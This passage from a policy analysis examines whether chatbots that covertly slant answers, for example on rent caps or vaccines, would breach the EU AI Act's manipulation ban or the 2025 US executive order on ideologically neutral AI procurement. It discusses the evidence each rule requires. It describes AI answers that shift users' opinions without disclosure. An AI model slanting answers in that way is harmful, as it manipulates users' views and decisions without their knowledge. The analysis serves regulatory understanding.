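| The aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour | Meets it only if people make a decision, such as how to vote, that they would not otherwise have made |
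| Significant harm results or is reasonably likely | Probably doesn't meet it |
| A plausible causal link connects the technique, the behaviour and the harm | An experiment could link the answer to the behaviour, but not easily to the harm |

DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, reads the guidelines as not requiring human intent to deceive, although the word "purposefully" suggests that someone has to intend the manipulation. On that reading, a latent slant is not automatically exempt. The Future of Privacy Forum adds that the ban may not apply if the manipulation is incidental and the company took appropriate steps to prevent and reduce it. A company would therefore be in a better position if it had regularly tested its chatbot for slant.

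The guidelines also cover subliminal techniques that affect people's opinions and values, not just their decisions. But the harm must still be significant, and it must be physical, psychological or financial. Holding a different opinion on rent caps isn't obviously any of these. A landlord might argue that the chatbot changed enough votes to pass a rent cap and cost landlords money, but tenants could likewise argue that defeating the cap cost them money.

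It is also hard to decide whether a very small shift is improper. The guidelines take scale and cumulative effects into account, but the Future of Privacy Forum says the effects on individuals should always be material and significant. Covert opinion change may consist of tiny average shifts across millions of people, and nobody can tell which of them the chatbot affected.

A regulator would therefore need a randomised comparison showing that the slant changed decisions as well as opinions, and separate evidence that those decisions were likely to cause significant harm. A regulator could more realistically meet this standard for medical questions. If balanced answers made a vaccine look riskier than it was, and fewer people got vaccinated, the resulting illness could count as significant harm.

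The ban does not cover lawful persuasion. According to the guidelines, as quoted by DLA Piper, lawful persuasion appeals to reason and emotions but also "explains the AI System's objectives and functioning". A slanted answer appeals to reason but gives no such explanation, so it doesn't clearly qualify as lawful persuasion.

### The US order on ideological neutrality

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It directs federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, truth-seeking, is that models should answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, is that developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless those judgements are "prompted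 by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

The White House's Office of Management and Budget issued guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Agencies must get basic documents about a model from the vendor, and users must have a way to report answers that break the principles. Agencies can also ask for more detail, including how the developer tested the model for bias.

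The truth-seeking principle should discourage false balance, since giving a well-supported finding and a discredited one equal weight does not put accuracy first. The neutrality principle depends on intent. A vendor that secretly told its chatbot to favour one side of the rent-cap debate would probably breach it, but a latent slant that nobody intended might not. The EU's ban, by contrast, can apply without intent but requires significant harm.

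The two rules therefore call for different evidence. Under the US order, an agency wouldn't have to show that anyone's opinion changed. The most useful evidence would be the vendor's instructions to the model, training criteria and internal records. Tests of the answers could show a slant but, as Camargo's proof implies, couldn't show on their own whether someone had added it deliberately. Vendors can also comply with the order by disclosing their instructions or test results, so an openly documented judgement may be acceptable even if few users read about it.

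People can still dispute what counts as neutral. The order's main example of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, and critics can fairly object that this builds one side's view into the reference point. Supporters can reply that several audits found that models lean left, and that the government is entitled to specify what it buys. The order covers only federal purchases, so it would help someone asking about rent caps at home only if the vendor gave the public the same model with the same instructions.
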